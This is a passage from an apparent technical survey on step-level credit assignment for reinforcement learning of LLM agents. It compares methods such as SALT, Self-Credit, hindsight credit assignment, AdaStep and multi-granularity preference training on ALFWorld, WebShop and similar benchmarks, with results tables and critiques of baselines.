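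SALT changes little when the agent's input and output are identical in both episodes, because the two updates cancel under GRPO anyway. It should make more difference when two attempts take the same action after different reasoning or a different early history.

With a small model on ALFWorld, SALT worked best when it matched the last two or three actions and observations. Matching only the latest did worse than plain GRPO because it merged situations that weren't equivalent. When the last five had to match, few steps did, and the result fell back towards GRPO's. SALT also needs enough attempts to find matches. It did slightly worse than GRPO with four attempts per task and better with eight or more.

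The researchers also tested SALT on AppWorld's everyday apps, where exact matches are rare because actions and observations are free text. SALT converts the text into vectors and treats two states as the same if their vectors are similar enough. For a 32-billion-parameter model, success rose from 61.5% with GRPO to 66.2% with SALT on the normal test, but only from 36.3% to 36.8% on the harder one, according to the results table. The paper's text lists GRPO at 30.1% on the harder test, which would make the gain much larger. Approximate matching also risks treating different states as the same. For example, two baskets with the same coat in different sizes have nearly the same description, but only one leads to success.

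*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) matches search agents' turns by their results. Two searches count as the same if they retrieve largely the same documents, even if the wording differs. During a long task, the agent writes summaries of its progress and cites the turns that provided important evidence. In a successful attempt, cited turns get extra credit, and the most goes to turns cited in several successes and no failures. The extra credit disappears if the same turn is cited in a failed attempt. In a failed attempt, a turn gets a larger penalty if it is cited in several failures and no successes. An agent therefore can't easily raise its rewards by citing everything, because it would cite the same turns in its failed attempts.

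On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest of the other training methods, which included GiGPO, by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a larger one. The test has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions.

### Credit in hindsight

Another approach doesn't need repeated states. It asks whether an action looks more likely once the result is known. In classical *hindsight credit assignment*, the ratio for an action is:

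$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{ success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

In the shopping example, the agent inspects after the search in half of all attempts but in 80% of successful ones, so the ratio for inspecting is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Multiplying this by the overall success rate of 0.5 gives 0.8, the Q-value of inspecting. For buying at once, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the Q-value is 0.2.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate the numerator of this fraction by giving the language model the successful ending and measuring the probability it then assigns to each action. This takes about 8% of the training time because the model only has to score existing text. They then divide by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the episode, rather than by the action's original probability.

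The substitute can favour routine steps. Suppose that, given the ending, the model assigns 98% to the search, 80% to the inspection and 92% to the purchase. Dividing each by their 90% average gives ratios of 1.09, 0.89 and 1.02. The search gets the most credit even though the agent always begins with it, and the inspection gets the least. Their true ratios are 1 and 1.6. The method partly corrects this by ignoring negative hindsight signals in successful episodes. In failed episodes the return is 0, so the ratio has no effect and can't identify the mistake.

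Even so, the method did about as well as GiGPO. It also shortened WebShop episodes from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

### How strong is outcome-only training?

The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. Programs judged success, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Source of the results | Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: with step credit | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: with step credit |
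|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GiGPO | 77.6% | 90.8% | 66.1% | 72.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Hindsight | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Li and colleagues | SALT | 72.5% | 77.8% | 72.4% | 76.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | GiGPO | 80.5% | 92.7% | 66.1% | 77.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | AdaStep | 80.5% | 97.7% | 66.1% | 82.4% |

Step credit helped in every row, but the results for plain GRPO vary almost as much as the gains. On WebShop, plain GRPO scored between 66.1% and 72.4% in these papers and 80.1% in the iStar tests, which is higher than the results with step credit in four of the five rows. Training set-ups differ between papers, and Tan and colleagues copied their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier work instead of rerunning the methods. A comparison with a copied baseline therefore can't show how much of a gain comes from step credit and how much from the rest of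 the set-up.

A better comparison changes only the credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. They use the two advantages from GiGPO, one for the episode and one for the step, in different proportions:

| Credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.9% |
| Step only | 84.6% |
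| Half and half | 93.1% |
| More step credit for surprising responses | 96.9% |
| The same weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

Here a response is surprising if the agent gave its words a low probability. Step credit alone was no better than episode credit alone, but combining them improved results. The drop after shuffling suggests that it matters which steps receive the credit. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many saved versions on validation tasks. The episode-only result is also well above the 72.8% that the paper cites from earlier work for GRPO, which again shows how much the set-up matters.

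Results also vary with model size. In the AdaStep tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success on WebShop from the baseline's 38.8% to 64.6%, but both methods scored 71.1% on ALFWorld.

According to Zhao and colleagues, *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu and colleagues, 2026) argues that step credit may not be needed, because outcome-only training can be enough for long tasks if the agent explores widely. Exploration matters because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of 8 contains at least one success 34% of the time, while a group of 64 does so 96% of the time. More attempts also average out more of the noise from unrelated steps. Step credit and extra attempts are thus partly substitutes, so a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation.

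The video-editing results fit this view on the shorter tasks. On Fine Cut, outcome-only training gained just 0.050, but the experiment didn't test whether more attempts, or more varied ones, would have closed the gap.

### Comparisons at several lengths

The methods so far compute credit from a numerical outcome. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, start from pairs, as a method for human comparisons would, and train on pairs of three lengths at once:

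- Whole episodes that attempt the same task.
- The rest of an episode from a given step, after the same history.
- Short groups of actions, such as finding an object or operating an appliance, also after the same history.

GPT-4o produced the expert episodes used as the preferred side of each pair, and the agent produced the other side. The researchers kept a whole-episode pair only if the agent's attempt earned a lower reward from the environment than the expert's. Humans made none of the comparisons. In the best version, GPT-4o also divided the expert episodes into groups of actions.

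Each of the three kinds of pair has its own DPO loss, and training adds these losses to a loss for imitating the expert. Training starts with pairs of short groups in which one is clearly better, then adds longer groups and closer pairs. To measure how close a pair is, the method finishes the task five times after each group and compares the average results.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model over three runs. The last column averages several measures from ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of database tasks.

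| Training | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 73.6% | 31.8% | 60.9 |
| Whole-episode pairs | 77.9% | 33.2% | 63.5 |
| Step pairs | 78.1% | 33.7% | 63.8 |
| All three lengths | 84.1% | 35.2% | 67.3 |

Removing the pairs of action groups hurt performance more than removing either of the other kinds of pair. Gao and colleagues also prove that groups of a suitable length reduce variance with little added bias, but the proof relies on discounting. With γ = 0.99, β = 0.1, rewards of up to 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, their formula requires groups of 528 actions, far longer than any episode in these tests. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the proof.

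On WebShop, combining the lengths added only about two points, and the final 35% is far below what GRPO and GiGPO achieve with models of the same size. The set-ups differ, but one likely reason is that this method trains on a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO and GiGPO keep collecting new attempts as the agent improves.

*Crayotter* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of turning judgements of whole episodes into step rewards. It trains a video-editing agent with "group-relative preference backpropagation" (the title's term). As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method takes a ranking of finished videos for the same task and turns it into credit for segments of consecutive editing actions, each from one stage of the work. A full ranking carries much more information than a single comparison, up to about 15 bits for eight videos, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways. But the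 ranking doesn't show which stage made a video better, so, as with any redistribution, the result depends on how well the method divides the credit.

### Comparisons by people

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) presents a method for learning from comparisons of complete conversations. The main test was a simulated lesson in which one language model taught another, and a language model rather than a person chose the better conversation.

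The results on ALFWorld, WebShop, AppWorld and the trailer tasks don't involve human comparisons either. SWEET-RL and both systems called AgentPRM also relied on programs or models. These experiments show how well step credit works when the outcome signal is consistent and nearly free, but not when it comes from raters who disagree, tire or overlook a mistake.

Video editing would be a practical place to find out, because a long episode can produce a short result. One of the Fine Cut tasks has a finished video of just under 13 seconds, but the untrained agent averaged 87 turns on tasks of this type. Each GRPO run in the experiment targeted 16 tasks per update, with 8 attempts at each, or 6,400 attempts over 50 updates. Pairing each attempt with another at the same task would give 3,200 comparisons, which people could make in about 27 hours at half a minute each.
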